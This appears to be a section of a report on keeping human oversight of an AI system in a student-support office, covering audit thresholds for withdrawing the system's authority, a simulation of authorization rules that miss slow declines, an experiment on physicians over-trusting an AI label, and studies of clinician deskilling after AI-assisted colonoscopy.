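An audit protects students only if the office has decided what result would make it withdraw the system's authority. Suppose the system normally makes errors in 2% of cases, and the office audits 50 cases a week and returns the system to the approval stage if it finds four or more errors in a week. At the 2% error rate, this would happen by chance about once a year. If the error rate jumped to 10%, the office would have a 75% chance of noticing in the first week. If it only doubled to 4%, the office would have a 14% chance of noticing each week and would take about seven weeks on average to react.

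Some rules can fail to catch a slow decline. *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (Shihab, Felde and colleagues, 2026) simulates a rule that raises an AI agent's authority slowly and cuts it immediately. The rule gives the agent a readiness score between roughly 0 and 0.8, based on trust, stability and risk. The agent moves up a level after three consecutive scores comfortably above its current level, and can lose authority only if its score falls by more than 0.10 in a single step.

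In 100 simulated runs with a sudden decline, a rule that reacted to sudden drops cut the agent's authority at once. A slower rule, which waited for three low scores, took two steps longer. When the researchers spread the same decline over 5 to 20 steps, the sudden-drop rule cut authority in only four runs. Under that rule, the agent kept more authority than its score justified for an average of 16 to 19 of the 20 steps in the period of decline, compared with about 10 under the slower rule.

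The simulation used invented scores and abstract levels of authority, so its numbers don't predict what would happen in an office, but the weakness comes from the rule itself. If the student-support system's accuracy fell by two points a week for ten weeks, a rule triggered only by a ten-point weekly drop would never take effect. The office therefore also needs to compare recent results with the accuracy it required at promotion.

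An invented set of triggers for the office might look like this:

| What happens | What the office does |
|---|---|
| One grave error | Suspends that permission and checks similar recent cases |
| Four or more errors in a week's 50 audits | Returns that kind of case to the approval stage |
| Error rate over the last 500 audits is above the limit set at promotion | Does the same, even if no single week looked bad |
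| Advisers miss most of the seeded errors | Stops counting low correction rates as evidence for promotion |
| The vendor updates the software or a data feed changes | Repeats the tests before the system acts alone again |

Nobody seems to have tested this combination, but existing proposals include some of its parts. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* lowers an agent's authority only for the category of fault in which it has failed too often, and prompts a review when people repeatedly overrule the agent. *Soei* (2026), a framework for AI agents that write software, automatically demotes an agent if repeated tests show that a model upgrade has made it worse.

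After withdrawing authority from the AI, the office has to find out what went wrong. Weber and Taneja distinguish between an AI that has got worse, a professional whose methods have changed and a change in the standard of evaluation. If the university has introduced a new fee policy, for example, advisers may start correcting messages that would have been right a month ago. The office should then give the system the new policy before trying to improve the model. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* also suggests a waiting period before authority can change again, so that a system near a threshold doesn't repeatedly gain and lose authority.

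### Why seeing the outcomes may not be enough

Experienced advisers may not notice a failing system on their own. The physicians in the heart-sound experiment mostly didn't report the AI's decline, but they never learned the right answers. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (*PLOS Digital Health*, 2026), Vinas, Blanco and Matute showed physicians the outcome after every decision, and most still didn't work out that the AI was wrong.

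A total of 223 physicians, split between two experiments, treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The physicians decided whether to give each patient the drug, then saw whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless, because the drug worked equally well for both groups in the first experiment and didn't work for either in the second.

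| | Experiment 1 (105 physicians) | Experiment 2 (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who recovered with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Patients who recovered without it | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients given the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients given the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Drug's effectiveness for "highly sensitive" patients, as judged by physicians (0–100) | 69.5 | 67.6 |
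| Drug's effectiveness for "less sensitive" patients, as judged by physicians (0–100) | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct answer for both groups | 50 | 0 |

Physicians in the first experiment rated the AI's reliability at 3.65 out of 5, above the midpoint, after treating all 60 patients. In the second experiment, physicians believed the label and also thought a useless drug had a substantial effect.

The physicians' own treatment choices made it harder to see that the label was wrong. In the first experiment, the average physician gave the drug to about 27 "highly sensitive" patients and 17 "less sensitive" ones. With a 70% recovery rate in both groups, about 19 and 12 of them would have recovered. Anyone who remembered only the number of recoveries would think that the drug worked better for the first group. To notice the error, a physician had to compare the recovery rates of treated patients in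 the two groups, while seeing the outcomes one at a time.

The experiments have important limits. The physicians knew nothing about the patients except the AI's labels, and nobody had told them whether the AI had been validated. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to it could have been reasonable under those conditions. The physicians rated the AI's reliability only once, at the end of the first experiment, so the study can't show whether their trust fell during the experiment. The study also had no group without labels, so it is hard to know how much of the error came from the AI.

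People can also overreact to mistakes. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, describes studies in which clinicians' trust collapsed after they saw an AI make errors, even though it was still performing within the expected range. An adviser's impression of the system could therefore be too favourable or too harsh. The office should count results for each kind of student, show advisers those totals, and use them to decide when to withdraw the AI's authority. It would be worth testing whether a running total would have corrected the physicians' beliefs.

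### Can the experts still take over?

Withdrawing the AI's authority works only if the office has enough advisers to take the cases back and their judgment is still good after months of leaving those cases to the system.

The best-known evidence that it might not be comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced an AI to help find polyps, which was on or off depending on the date. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before its introduction with 648 from the three months afterwards, all performed without AI. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years' experience.

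Before doctors had the AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients. After its introduction, they found one in 22.4% of patients when working without it. This drop of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained associated with the AI's introduction after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. With the AI on, the detection rate was 25.3%, higher than without it but no better than before its introduction.

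The study can't establish that the AI caused the drop. The centres performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, up from 795 in the first. Poland had suspended its screening programme, so the centres could take more patients from the waiting list. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that fatigue or lack of time could explain the lower detection rate. Osmani also doubted that people with long experience would lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead.

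Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the researchers had no data on how long endoscopists spent inspecting the bowel, which can greatly affect how much they find. The patients in the two periods may also have differed in ways the analysis didn't capture. The centres with the highest initial detection rates had the largest drops, and Budzyń and colleagues accept that some of this could be a return to normal after an unusually good period.

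Later studies are more reassuring. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a 2025 editorial, describes research by Okumura and colleagues that followed endoscopists at one centre for three years and included over 4,700 matched colonoscopies. Their detection rate without AI didn't decline, and those who were already good at finding adenomas improved. However, the research team included developers of the AI system, and the endoscopists could have improved for other reasons over three years.

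Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted how often the endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
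| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced group while it was on. Neither group's detection rate after the AI differed significantly from its rate before. But the results for the experienced group are compatible with a drop of about five percentage points, and three of the less experienced endoscopists did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase.

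The two studies also measured different things. The endoscopists in Poland worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, whereas those in Norway had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once people work without AI again. If so, a hospital that lost its AI overnight might have its worst results in the first few weeks.

Sánchez describes the Polish finding as an early signal from a single study and proposes that hospitals regularly check how well clinicians perform without AI. A blind audit does this for the student-support office because advisers judge the sampled cases unaided, which also gives them practice at the decisions they have handed over. However, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in one adviser's accuracy from 80% to 74%, the office would need about 770 of her judgments from before the handover and as many from afterwards.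 It can therefore realistically monitor the whole team, but not each adviser.

New advisers present a harder problem, because they may never learn to make the decisions that the system already handles. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, a 2026 review of five randomized trials with 3,158 patients, found that these endoscopists detected more adenomas while using AI. According to the review, the priority for research is to find out how well people trained with AI perform without it. Until this is known, the office could have new advisers handle some cases of every kind by themselves, including the kinds the system normally settles.
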